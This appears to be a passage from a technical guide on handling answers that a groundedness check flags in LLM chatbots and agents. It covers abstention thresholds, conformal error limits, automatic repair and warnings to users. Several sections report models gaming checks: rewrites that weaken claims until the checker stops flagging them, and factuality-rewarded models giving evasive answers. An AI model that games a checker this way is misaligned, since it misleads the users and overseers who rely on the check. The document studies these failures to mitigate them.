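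The cost of review is the easiest to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, multiplies review time by hourly pay. For a support chat, the estimate should also include something for the customer's wait. The cost of a wrong answer is mostly a judgment, so it's worth checking whether doubling or halving it changes the decision.

The rule also works with a detector that only gives a yes or no. If 5% of answers are wrong, p is 0.29 for the answers the earlier detector flags and 0.012 for the rest. At the first row's costs, the system should send flagged answers to reviewers and serve the others. If 10% of answers are wrong, p for the unflagged answers rises to 0.026, just over the limit, so they should go to reviewers too, and the detector no longer saves any work.

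### Accurate probabilities and accurate reviewers

The rule fails if the detector's scores are poor estimates of p. If a detector puts p at 0.02 when it is really 0.10, the system serves the answer at an expected cost of 2, four times the cost of review. If the detector overestimates p, the system withholds good answers. In the Leiden study, the claim checker's scores implied a p above 0.9 for a group of claims, but annotators marked only 46% of them as unsupported. A system that trusted those scores would block claims that should go to a reviewer.

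Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, tested a similar rule on 47,837 computer support requests. Software had to send each request to one of eight departments or leave it to a person. The penalty was 0 for a correct routing, 1 for leaving the request to a person and 5 for a wrong routing. If the software's probabilities are accurate, it should therefore route a request itself when it is at least 80% sure of the department.

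A simple classifier trained on 33,486 of the requests misrouted 15.3% of the test requests when it had to route them all. Gupta then chose a confidence threshold using separate data and applied it to the test set. Misroutings fell to 3.5%, and the average penalty per request fell from 0.763 to 0.472. Those figures imply that about 30% of requests went to a person. The best threshold was 0.60 instead of 0.80, which suggests that the classifier was right more often than its probabilities indicated.

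Language models given only instructions and a few examples did much worse. GPT-4o-mini gave every routing a confidence score of 100%, but was right 45.9% of the time. Gupta recalibrated the scores with a standard method, which changed every 100% to 48%. That score is accurate on average, but it is the same for right and wrong routings, so the rule sends every request to a person. The same happened in seven of the eight tests with language models, and in the eighth the model could route only 19 of 1,000 requests. These are old models and the task isn't a groundedness check, but the problem applies to any detector. Recalibration can correct the level of a detector's scores, but a threshold is useful only if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

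Reviewers also have to be right nearly all the time. If they pass a share m of the wrong answers they see, review costs 0.5 + 20mp instead of 0.5. With m at 20%, as in the table's last row, blocking costs less than review when p is above 0.10, so it would be better to block the flagged answers with a p of 0.29. Reviewers who reject correct answers raise the cost of review further.

### Answering fewer questions

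A *selective* system answers only when its confidence score is above a threshold. Its *coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and its *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, also lowers the risk.

In *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026), a RAG system answered questions from a set designed to mislead it. Its accuracy was 52.6% when it answered everything, 62.0% when it withheld the least certain 20% of answers, and 78.0% when it withheld half. For 1,000 questions, that means:

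| Coverage | Right answers served | Wrong answers served | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 526 | 474 | 0 |
| 80% | 496 | 304 | 30 |
| 50% | 390 | 110 | 136 |

The first 200 withheld answers include 30 correct ones (15%), and the next 300 include 106 (35%). Preventing more errors therefore means withholding more correct answers for each error caught, and the cost rule determines where to stop.

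Coverage and risk can also be misleading when used to compare two different systems. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that adding its research software to a language model reduced errors among attempted answers from 51.8% to 10.4%, while coverage fell from 84.4% to 62.8%. Right answers rose from about 407 to 563 per 1,000 questions, so the software must have improved some answers as well as withholding others. Coverage and risk alone could make this look like a trade of coverage for accuracy.

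### Conformal abstention

An operator may prefer to set a limit on errors instead of estimating costs. *Conformal abstention* chooses a threshold that keeps errors under such a limit, with a mathematical guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use this procedure:

1. Collect n questions with known answers, called the calibration set.
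2. Have the model answer them, give each answer a confidence score, and mark it right or wrong.
3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that score above it, which the system would serve.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which (wrong answers served + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the limit.

With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers, because (49 + 1)/1,000 = 0.05. The added 1 allows for the next question, whose answer could be wrong.

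The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of all questions get a wrong answer, including those the system declines to answer. If the system answers only 40% of questions, up to 12.5% of the answers it gives could be wrong (0.05/0.40). The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, so an operator with an unlucky set may exceed the 5% limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter versions that hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

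The method was tested on puzzles about people's schedules, with an early Gemini model and an error limit of 10%. The confidence score was how many of ten extra answers agreed with the original. With 3,200 calibration questions, the system withheld 11.2% of its answers and got 6.5% of all questions wrong. When the score was instead the probability the model assigned to the answer, the system withheld 21.9% and got 8.4% wrong. The guarantee holds for any score, but a poor score or a small calibration set makes the system withhold more. With 15 calibration questions, even one served error would give (1 + 1)/16 = 12.5%, which is over the limit, so the threshold had to exclude every error and the system withheld 58% of its answers.

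### Limiting errors among the answers served

Operators usually care more about the error rate among served answers, since those are the only ones customers see. That rate is harder to control, because raising the threshold can increase it by removing proportionally more right answers than wrong ones. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that ordinary conformal thresholds don't generally limit this rate.

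If a system uses the threshold at which the error rate in the calibration set just meets the limit, its true error rate can still exceed that limit. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested this approach on models that choose between fixed options. Wherever the limit made a difference, the true error rate exceeded it in 39% to 53% of trials. With methods that leave a margin for chance, it did so in less than 4%.

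*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses such a margin in a system with two thresholds. The model first answers from memory. If its uncertainty is too high, the system retrieves documents and tries again, and if the second answer is also too uncertain, it abstains. For each pair of thresholds, the method counts the answers served in the calibration set and the errors among them. It then calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. With a limit of 5%, for example, the probability of seeing no errors in 45 answers is about 10% (0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.10). The method keeps only pairs for which this probability is low enough, after correcting for testing many pairs, and chooses the one that serves the most answers.

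In one test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered trivia questions with a 15% limit on the error rate. BalanceRAG served 2,073 right answers with an error rate of 13.8%. Within the same limit, the model alone served 1,371 right answers, and a system that always retrieved documents served 1,876. On two other question sets, always retrieving usually did slightly better than BalanceRAG.

Tightening BalanceRAG's limit from 15% to 11% removed about 150 wrong answers but also 430 right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as withholding a right one, but not if it does only twice as much.

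Any such limit has a minimum price. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives it for a model that is wrong on a share μ of questions and a limit of α:

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

To reduce errors from 5% to 1%, a system has to withhold at least 4% of its answers with a perfect detector, and more with a real one. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the share of served answers that are right. Its best method averaged 75% across six datasets, so an operator can have a valid guarantee even when a quarter of the served answers are wrong.

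### When live questions change

All of these guarantees assume that live questions are drawn from the same population as the calibration set. In a support chat, this assumption fails when the company launches a product, rewrites its help pages or switches models.

Kotte found that when thresholds calibrated on one dataset were used on another, the error rate among served answers exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 tests. Even within a single dataset, 15 of 25 configurations exceeded their limits when the calibration and test questions came from different parts of it, taken in order.

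Adjusting the threshold as errors came in reduced the second figure to one in 25, but left the first at 14 in 16. A system that receives labels only for the answers it serves can't detect whether the withheld ones have become better or worse. A monitor that also received labels for the withheld answers stayed within the limit in all 16 tests. Operators should therefore have people check samples of both served and withheld answers.

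Averages can hide these failures. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a small model calibrated partly on changed data had an average error rate of 7.5%, below the 10% limit, but it exceeded the limit in 8 of 27 tests.

### Contradictions, missing conditions and ambiguous questions

A system can use a score or an error limit to decide whether to withhold an answer, but not how to fix it. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks return one of seven findings instead of a score, and AWS recommends an action for each finding.

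| Finding | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Valid | Serve the answer and log the finding |
| Invalid | Rewrite the answer using the rules it breaks, and block it if several rewrites fail |
| Satisfiable | Rewrite the answer to add the missing condition, or ask the user about it |
| Impossible | Ask the user to clarify, and check the policy if the problem continues |
| Translation ambiguous | Ask the user what they meant |
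| Too complex | Break the input into smaller parts, or say that the answer could not be verified |
| No translations | Serve the answer without this check, or use another safeguard for off-topic questions |

Suppose an employee who has worked full-time for two years asks about parental leave, and the chatbot says they aren't eligible. Under the company's rule, they are eligible, so the system can use the rule to rewrite the reply without asking the employee anything.

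If the employee doesn't mention their hours, "Yes, you are eligible" leaves out the condition that they work full-time. The system can add the condition from the rule and reply, "Yes, if you work full-time," or it can ask about their hours. Adding the condition is quicker and works well when there is only one. With four or five, answering a question is easier for the employee than reading a paragraph of exceptions.

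If the employee writes in June, "I've been here since last year," they could have worked there for six months or 17. The rule requires more than 12 months, and no document shows which the employee meant. Regenerating the answer or retrieving again would only produce another guess, so the system has to ask the employee.

To have the model rewrite a flagged answer, AWS recommends giving it the original answer, the finding and the relevant rules, then checking the new answer. The application should stop after two to five attempts and return either the best answer with a warning or a default message. In a case like parental leave, the default message is safer because the answer has failed every check. If a rule in the policy was extracted wrongly, the model will rewrite a correct answer to match that rule.

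AWS also suggests logging each version of the answer, the action taken, and the policy version. An operator can use these records to later tell whether an error came from the original answer or from a rewrite.

### Matching the action to the cause

Most groundedness checks don't return findings like Amazon's, so the operator has to work out the cause of a flag from other evidence.

When the search step fails, the passages don't contain the answer. Qiu and colleagues' checker labels this case "insufficient", including when the passages are on the right topic but lack the necessary fact. Regenerating the answer from the same passages won't help, so the system should search again with different words and, if that fails, say what it couldn't find.

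If one help page lists the trial as 14 days and another lists it as 7, a detector may flag either answer, and a rewrite would just replace one figure with the other. The system can prefer the newer page if the dates are reliable. Otherwise it can show both figures with their sources, or ask an employee. Someone also has to correct the outdated page, or the next customer will have the same problem.

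When an otherwise correct answer includes an invented detail, such as priority email support, the natural choice is to repair the answer by removing that claim and keeping the others. A wrong dose may be the whole answer, though, and the system then has to replace it with the dose in the leaflet or withhold the answer.

The system should serve an answer unchanged when the flag is a false alarm, such as a flag on a greeting or a reasonable inference, but it can't tell which flags are false. A second detector of a different type can help. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong answers and flags 20% of right ones. If the flagged answers have a p of 0.29, p rises to 0.65 for those the second detector also flags and falls to 0.05 for those it passes. At the high-stakes costs, the system should block the first group and still send the second to a reviewer. If a wrong answer costs only 2, the system can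 serve the second group. Detectors often make the same mistakes, so the real gap between the two groups will be smaller.

### Answers already on the screen

Blocking, repair and review work only if the customer hasn't read the answer yet. If the chatbot streams its text and the check finishes afterwards, the system can only correct or withdraw what it has shown. It should do this visibly and identify the wrong claim, because a customer who has already read that verification isn't required may not notice if the sentence changes. The customer may also have closed the window, so if the error matters and the company has contact details, it should send a correction.

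Operators can avoid much of this by deciding whether to hold or stream an answer before it starts. A support chat could hold back replies about fees, deadlines and eligibility until they are checked, and stream the others. It could also check and release text one sentence at a time, which shortens the wait but risks false alarms when a sentence depends on a condition that appears later.

### Agents about to act

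An agent is a model that can take actions, such as issuing a refund or changing an account. Suppose a support agent writes in its working notes that new users don't need to verify their identity, and then activates a trial extension. No customer reads the notes, so a warning attached to them is useless. The system has to check the notes before the agent acts, and block the action if they are flagged.

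The same cost rule applies, with different costs. If a wrong refund costs 200 units and review still costs 0.5, the agent should act alone only when p is below 0.0025. A mistake in a draft email that an employee will read does little harm, so the agent can continue. The agent can also often check the facts directly, for example by looking up whether the customer has verified their identity. This check is easy and harmless, and it gives better evidence than another detector.

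DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that an agent makes this kind of choice every time it acts, since it could have asked a person instead. They tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. Each model received an estimate of how accurate its prediction was likely to be, then either acted on the prediction or handed the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to do either when the estimated accuracy was about 53%, while for GPT-5-nano that point was about 91%. Llama 3.3 70B handed over most decisions even when the estimated accuracy was very high. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its behavior.

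Giving the models the penalties for errors and for asking a person helped only partly. When an error carried four times the penalty of asking, Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-penalty choice 62.0% of the time without this information, 63.9% with it, and 78.8% when it could also reason at length first. GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7% to 87.1% with both the information and the reasoning. After training on worked examples of the calculation, the Qwen model was almost always right. But when the researchers removed the accuracy estimate, its output included a made-up one, and its score fell to about 84%.

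Stronger current models may do better, but the calculation is a single comparison, which ordinary software can make without error. An operator can therefore have the application, rather than the model, compare the detector's calibrated score with a fixed limit for each type of action and refuse the action if the score is missing.

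## Does automatic repair of a flagged answer work?

Automatic repair removes many of the errors in flagged answers, but it also deletes or changes many correct statements. The most detailed comparison of repair methods did not measure whether the repaired answers were useful. In most of this section, an error is a claim that the source documents don't support. Chain-of-Verification and FactCorrector target false statements instead.

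### Looking up evidence, or asking again

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, had a language model research and revise finished text in four steps:

1. The model writes questions that cover every part of the text.
2. A Google search finds five pages for each question, and software keeps the most relevant passage.
3. The model decides whether the passage and the text give the same answer to the question.
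4. If they don't, the model edits the text to agree with the passage, changing as little as possible.

Gao and colleagues measured how many sentences the evidence fully supported and how often the edited text kept its original intent. On answers to factual questions, RARR raised the share of supported sentences from 35% to 43% and kept the intent of 90% of the texts. An older editor raised support to 48% but kept the intent of only 16%, often because it reduced a whole passage to one sentence. Support alone is a poor measure of a repair because, as the researchers warn, an editor could reach 100% support by replacing the answer with any retrieved document.

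RARR also introduced errors. One text correctly gave NBC as the original channel of the series *In the Heat of the Night*. The search found an advertisement for reruns on MeTV, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV. In another text, Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and can therefore count to five on one hand. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion, which no longer followed.

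Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested a repair method in which the model doesn't consult any documents. The model drafts an answer, writes questions about the facts in it, answers those questions, and revises the draft. In one example, a draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, the model answers Chicago, so it removes her from the list. The method works better if the draft is left out of the prompt when the model answers the questions, because the model tends to repeat mistakes that are in its prompt.

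On biographies by Llama 65B, the share of correct facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Those averages imply that wrong facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography and correct ones only from about 9.3 to 8.8, which is a good trade. But the method can't fix an error that the model repeats every time. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model without outside evidence may confirm its own wrong answer.

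### Newer correction models

*Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) reports that several rounds of editing can fix summaries that one round can't. *HAD* (2025) presents models that detect, classify, locate and correct an error, but they handle only one faulty span per text. The free-trial answer has three faulty claims, so an operator would have to split it before using these models.

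Telling the model which words are suspect seems to help. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Llama 2 7B used a detector's feedback to revise 450 of its own RAGTruth answers. Feedback on individual words turned 36 answers from faulty to clean, compared with 29 when the feedback covered only the answer as a whole. However, another version of the same detector classified the answers as faulty or clean.

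IBM's *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti et al., 2026) searches for evidence on every claim in an answer and estimates how likely each claim is to be true given all the evidence together. A language model then revises the answer using the doubtful claims and the evidence on the false ones. The process repeats until the answer reaches a target score or stops improving.

With Llama 3.3 70B, the average share of claims that the automatic scorer rated as supported rose from 78% to 97% after repair by FactCorrector. But FactCorrector uses the same scorer to decide what to change. In a human review of 30 repaired answers, FactCorrector corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims, but it preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones and lost 27.7%. The answers averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, so the average repair fixed about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 correct claims.

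The researchers also tested repair on texts that needed little or no correction. On answers about history, where typically more than 89% of claims were already correct, FactCorrector changed the score very little, while most competing methods lowered it. On 100 true statements with conflicting evidence, FactCorrector changed the meaning of 13% to 40% of them, depending on the underlying model.

### Delete, replace or rewrite

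The Leiden study of August 2026 is the most detailed comparison of repairs to answers based on documents. Mulakkayala and colleagues took the 916 RAGTruth answers that their detector had flagged and split them into 7,926 claims. Qwen-2.5-32B, acting as the claim checker, gave 3,014 of the claims less than a 50% chance of being supported. The researchers then repaired those claims in three ways:

- *Delete* removes every one of these claims.
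- *Replace* substitutes the piece of source text that shares the most words with the claim. If the substitute fails a check, the claim is deleted.
- *Rewrite* has a smaller Qwen model reword the claim. If the new wording fails the check, the system tries replacement and then deletion.

The check rejects any number, date or name that isn't in the source, and reruns the claim checker on the edited text. These two examples come from a news summary and a restaurant overview.

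| | News summary | Restaurant overview |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." | "the menu is too scattered and overwhelming" |
| Flagged claim | "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." | "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." |
| Delete | Nothing left | Nothing left |
| Replace | "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." | "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." |
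| Rewrite | "She could face 15 years in prison." | "The ambiance is classy and casual." |

The source supports the prison sentence but not the arrest date. Deletion removes both, while the other two repairs keep the prison sentence. In the restaurant example, replacement turns a remark about the ambiance into a complaint about the menu, which is grounded but unrelated to the original.

Three language models then judged every version of every answer. Some figures below are calculated from differences and subgroup averages in the paper.

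| | Unchanged | Delete | Replace | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty according to Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Faulty according to Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Faulty according to Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | 74.8% | 80.1% |

Deletion reduced the share of answers judged faulty by 39, 26 and 4 percentage points, depending on the judge. Rewriting reduced it by 28, 21 and 2 points but kept more of the text. The repairs ranked in the same order under all three judges, although for Llama the gap between replacing and rewriting was not statistically significant.

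The rewriting system also deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 claims, or 54%. It reworded 913 and replaced the other 459 with source text. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the new versions, and many of them failed the check, so the results are weak evidence of how well a stronger model could rewrite.

The judges were poor at recognizing clean answers. Of the unchanged answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean, Qwen passed 25.6%, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. The human labels suggest that deletion worked much better than the judges' scores indicate. Among the claims the researchers could match to those labels, the claim checker missed only 171 unsupported ones. Even if each was in a different answer, fewer than one in five answers would still contain one, whereas the judges' figures were 54% to 95%. RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors, so the true figure is probably higher than one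 in five. The order of the three repairs is more reliable than the size of any improvement.

### Damage to good answers

The claim checker's precision at the 0.50 threshold is only 0.401, so most of the claims the system tried to repair were apparently fine.

Mulakkayala and colleagues report that repair edited 83.5% of "answers annotated clean", but this figure covers only the 176 clean answers that the detector had wrongly flagged. Repair changed about 147 of them. The other 1,581 clean answers never reached the repair step, so repair changed about 8% of all 1,757 clean answers.

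Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each clean answer it edited, and the 176 answers kept 74.6% of their text. The rewriting system dropped an average of 1.3 claims, and the answers kept 90.0% of their text.

Some of these edits may have removed real errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* reports that relabeling found unsupported content in 676 RAGTruth answers that the original annotators had marked as clean. The Leiden data don't show how many of the 147 edits were justified, so someone would have to read the answers to find out.

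In live use, most of the answers the repair system edits could be good ones. In the earlier example, where 5% of 1,000 answers are faulty, the detector flags 39 faulty answers and 95 good ones. If the system edits them at the same rates as in the Leiden study, it will change about 38 faulty answers and 79 good ones.

An operator can reduce the damage by repairing only the claims that score very low. Lowering the claim checker's threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 would have spared 451 apparently good claims and let through 83 more unsupported ones. The lower threshold is better if letting through an unsupported claim is twice as bad as losing a good one (83 × 2 = 166, which is less than 451), but worse if it is 20 times as bad (83 × 20 = 1,660).

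### Why deleting text improves the score

Deleting text can lower a hallucination score even when no checker chooses what to delete, and an empty answer gets a perfect score. The 916 flagged answers average 8.7 claims, and annotators marked about 17% of the matched claims as unsupported. If unsupported claims were distributed at random, about 81% of answers of this length would contain at least one. The Leiden deletion system removed 38% of claims, and deleting the same share at random would reduce that 81% to about 64%.

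Deletion that ignores the source produced a drop of 17 points. The Leiden study did not compare its results with random deletion, so it's unclear how much of the judged improvement came from removing the right claims and how much from shortening the answers.

The amount of text kept doesn't measure quality either. The sentence about the menu counts as retained content, although it replaced a remark about something else. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were complete, helpful or fluent, so they decline to recommend any of the three repairs.

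Deletion can also make an answer misleading. Suppose a support chatbot writes, "You can get a seven-day extension. You have to be a new user who has verified their identity." If the checker wrongly flags the second sentence, deleting it leaves an offer that seems to apply to everyone. The remaining sentence may pass a groundedness check, because the help page mentions a seven-day extension.

Anthropic's guide for developers recommends having the model find a direct quote for each claim and replace any claim that lacks one with empty brackets. A customer may find the brackets odd, but an employee reviewing the answer can see where a claim was removed.

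### Microsoft's correction feature

Microsoft added a preview of automatic correction to its groundedness detection service in September 2024 and announced it in the blog post *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (2024). According to Microsoft, customers had asked what they could do with a flagged answer besides block it.

When the service finds an ungrounded sentence, it sends a new request to a language model, which compares the sentence with the source documents. According to Neowin's *Microsoft announces new tool to detect and correct hallucinated content*, the service may remove the sentence if the documents contain nothing related to it, and if they do contain related content, the model rewrites the sentence to match them. In the free-trial answer, the service should therefore delete the claim about priority email support and correct the statement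 that verification isn't required.

In Microsoft's examples, the service changes a patient's name from Kevin to Jane and the date of the Battle of Hastings from 1065 to 1066. These repairs are easy because each text contains one wrong detail and the source gives the right one. A repair can also lose a condition. In the interest-rate example, the service corrects the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%" but leaves out the source's date, July 2024. A customer who reads the answer two years later will mistake an old rate for the current one.

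Microsoft's documentation does not report how often the corrections are right or how often the feature changes a correct sentence, so an operator should test the feature on correct answers as well as faulty ones.

Vectara sells a similar corrector, which returns the text with minimal changes and a description of each one. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), an application can also keep the original on screen, mark the doubtful parts and offer the corrected version as an option. The reader can then see what the repair changed if it is wrong.

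### Amazon's rewriting loop

When an answer fails Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, AWS recommends that the model rewrite it and the application check it again, usually for at most two to five rounds. If no version passes, the application returns either a fallback message or the best answer with a warning. A customer who gets the warning still has to work out which part of the answer to doubt, so a fallback message is the better default for anything involving money, health or eligibility.

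A "valid" finding applies only to what the rules cover, so a rewrite can correct an employee's eligibility for parental leave, add a made-up detail about pay, and still pass. The loop also ignores text that the operator has labeled as source documents, so the application should run a grounding check on the final version too.

A vague rewrite can also end the repair loop. "Please ask HR about your leave" makes no claim that the rules cover, so the finding may be "no translations". If the application serves answers with this finding, the employee gets one that breaks no rules but still doesn't know whether they are eligible.

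### Passing the check without fixing the error

Any system that rewrites an answer until it passes a check may stop at a version that is still wrong, because each round is another chance for the checker to miss the error. Regenerating a flagged answer has the same problem.

The best evidence comes from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026). In this study, GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with passages from European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer if a claim appeared to contradict them, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran each of four search settings three times, which produced 1,920 final answers.

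They then examined all 606 claims the checker flagged in the first round. Only 284 of the flags (47%) identified real errors, and 235 were mistakes by the checker. Most of the rest were for claims that were correct according to a different source or followed another version of the guideline. After grouping repeated claims, they traced what happened to 59 real errors and 75 correct claims that the checker had wrongly flagged.

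| Result of the loop | 59 real errors | 75 correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ended up correct | 38 | 18 |
| Became weaker or narrower | 8 | 17 |
| Became wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Stayed the same despite the flag | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Varied between runs or settings | 2 | 5 |

The loop fixed 64% of the real errors but turned 20% of the wrongly flagged correct claims into errors. It weakened another 17 correct claims. Masimov and colleagues say the model weakens a claim until the checker stops flagging it. For instance, a rewrite might change "doctors should" to "doctors may", which passes the check but is less useful to a doctor who needs to know how strong the recommendation is.

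The checker still flagged 49 real errors in the final answers, and the rewriting itself had introduced 17 of them, or 35%.

The headline figure, that 1.7% of final answers contained a real error, counts only errors that the checker was still flagging. A doctor reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and the results suggest that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. Over the whole experiment, that is about 450 wrong claims, or roughly one for every four answers. The 95% range is wide, from 95 to 963, but even the low end is well above the 49 errors in the headline count.

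The Leiden results also suggest that a checker can overrate repairs it guided. Qwen-2.5-32B was both the claim checker and one of the judges. Deletion improved scores by 39 points when Qwen judged the answers and by 26 points when Llama did, from similar starting levels. Qwen may be a better judge, but it's also likely to miss the same errors in both roles. Vectara's *Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* has a similar weakness, because the company measured its corrector's improvement with its own detector.

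Training can produce a more extreme version of the problem. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that models rewarded only for factual accuracy learned to write shorter, less detailed answers. When the researchers also rewarded detail, one model answered a question about who Leon Wildes was by saying he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law, so they had to add a reward for relevance and overall quality. A repair loop doesn't train the model, but it also accepts whatever passes the check, so it needs a separate test of whether the new version still answers the question.

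A second checker can prevent some of the damage. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reassess the 606 flags, and it agreed with 383 of them, including 234 of the 284 real errors. Repairing a claim only when both models flagged it would have raised precision from 47% to 61% and prevented nearly half of the 44 cases in which rewriting did harm, but it would have left 50 real errors unrepaired. GPT-5.4 also agreed with 113 of the first checker's 235 mistakes, so both models can be wrong about the same claim.

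## Do warnings and human reviewers catch the errors?

An operator that doesn't want to rely on automatic repair can show a flagged answer with a warning or send it to an employee, but either way a person has to notice the error. In experiments, general warnings help a little. Highlighting particular sentences or linking to sources often helps more, but people still miss many errors. In most of these experiments an error is a false statement, though in the main test of highlighting it is a statement that the source documents don't support.

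### General warnings

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people in the US a set of 18 questions with answers by GPT-3.5. Six answers were correct, six contained a small invention and six a large one. For a question whose correct answer is "white", the small invention was a pale violet hue and the large one was neon green. About half the participants saw a warning with every answer, saying that it might contain inaccurate information. All participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as catching an error.

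With the notice, people caught 32% of small inventions, up from 25%, and 57% of large ones, up from 48%. It didn't make people distrust correct answers, whose average rating was 3.98 without the notice and 4.00 with it. However, people were just as willing to "like" or share false answers as they were without the notice.

These conditions probably favored the warning, because two-thirds of the answers were wrong and the researchers asked about accuracy every time. A customer who wants a refund isn't rating the chatbot's accuracy, and most of its answers are right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the research on people who use AI advice to complete a task and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study it covers, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students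 used its diagnostic advice. In another, descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find its errors.

A permanent notice may also lose its effect as people get used to it, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) acknowledges this limitation of the disclaimer it tests. A support chat could instead attach a specific warning to the answers that need it, such as "This assistant sometimes gets eligibility rules wrong," and link to the rules.

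### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of doubt within the answer itself. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For two groups, the researchers began a random half of the AI's answers with a hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

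| AI answers shown | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half begin "I'm not sure, but..." or similar | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half begin "It's not clear, but..." or similar | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| None (no access to the AI) | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Since half the AI's answers were wrong, these averages imply that people rejected about 33% of wrong answers without hedges and 48% with first-person hedges. They rejected only about 5% of right answers without hedges and slightly fewer with first-person hedges. These percentages are approximate because the averages come from a statistical model, but the researchers also attributed the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers, based on an exploratory analysis. The impersonal hedge had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

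A hedge placed at random gives no information about which answers are wrong, so the benefit must come from people being more careful. In the first-person group, accuracy was about the same on hedged answers (75.7%) and unhedged ones (73.6%), which suggests that the hedges made people more careful in general. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system. The group with no AI did slightly better than any group that had it, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

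### Confidence labels

An operator might prefer to print the detector's score beside the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several such labels on 5,151 US adults who use AI. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. Some screenshots showed a high or low confidence label, a percentage, or source icons. The researchers randomly paired confidence levels with right and wrong answers. One wrong answer gave the starting dose of a blood pressure drug as 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

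People who saw a confidence level rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. Their average ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the label influenced them about as much as whether the answer was right. Both effects are small, and participants had no practical task that required them to check the answers. But a label that influences people this much will mislead them whenever the score behind it is wrong.

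People also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. The eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed variously took it to be the chance that the answer was correct, the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. A label such as "85% confident" on a groundedness check should at least make clear that it refers to support from the documents, since a grounded answer can still be false.

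### Explanations and links to sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and an AI answer to each. Half the AI's answers were wrong. Each answer appeared either alone or with a paragraph explaining it, three links to sources, or both. In the table, an error counts as caught if the person answered correctly despite the AI's wrong answer.

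| What came with the answer | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| An explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Links to sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Both | 23.1% | 20.1% |

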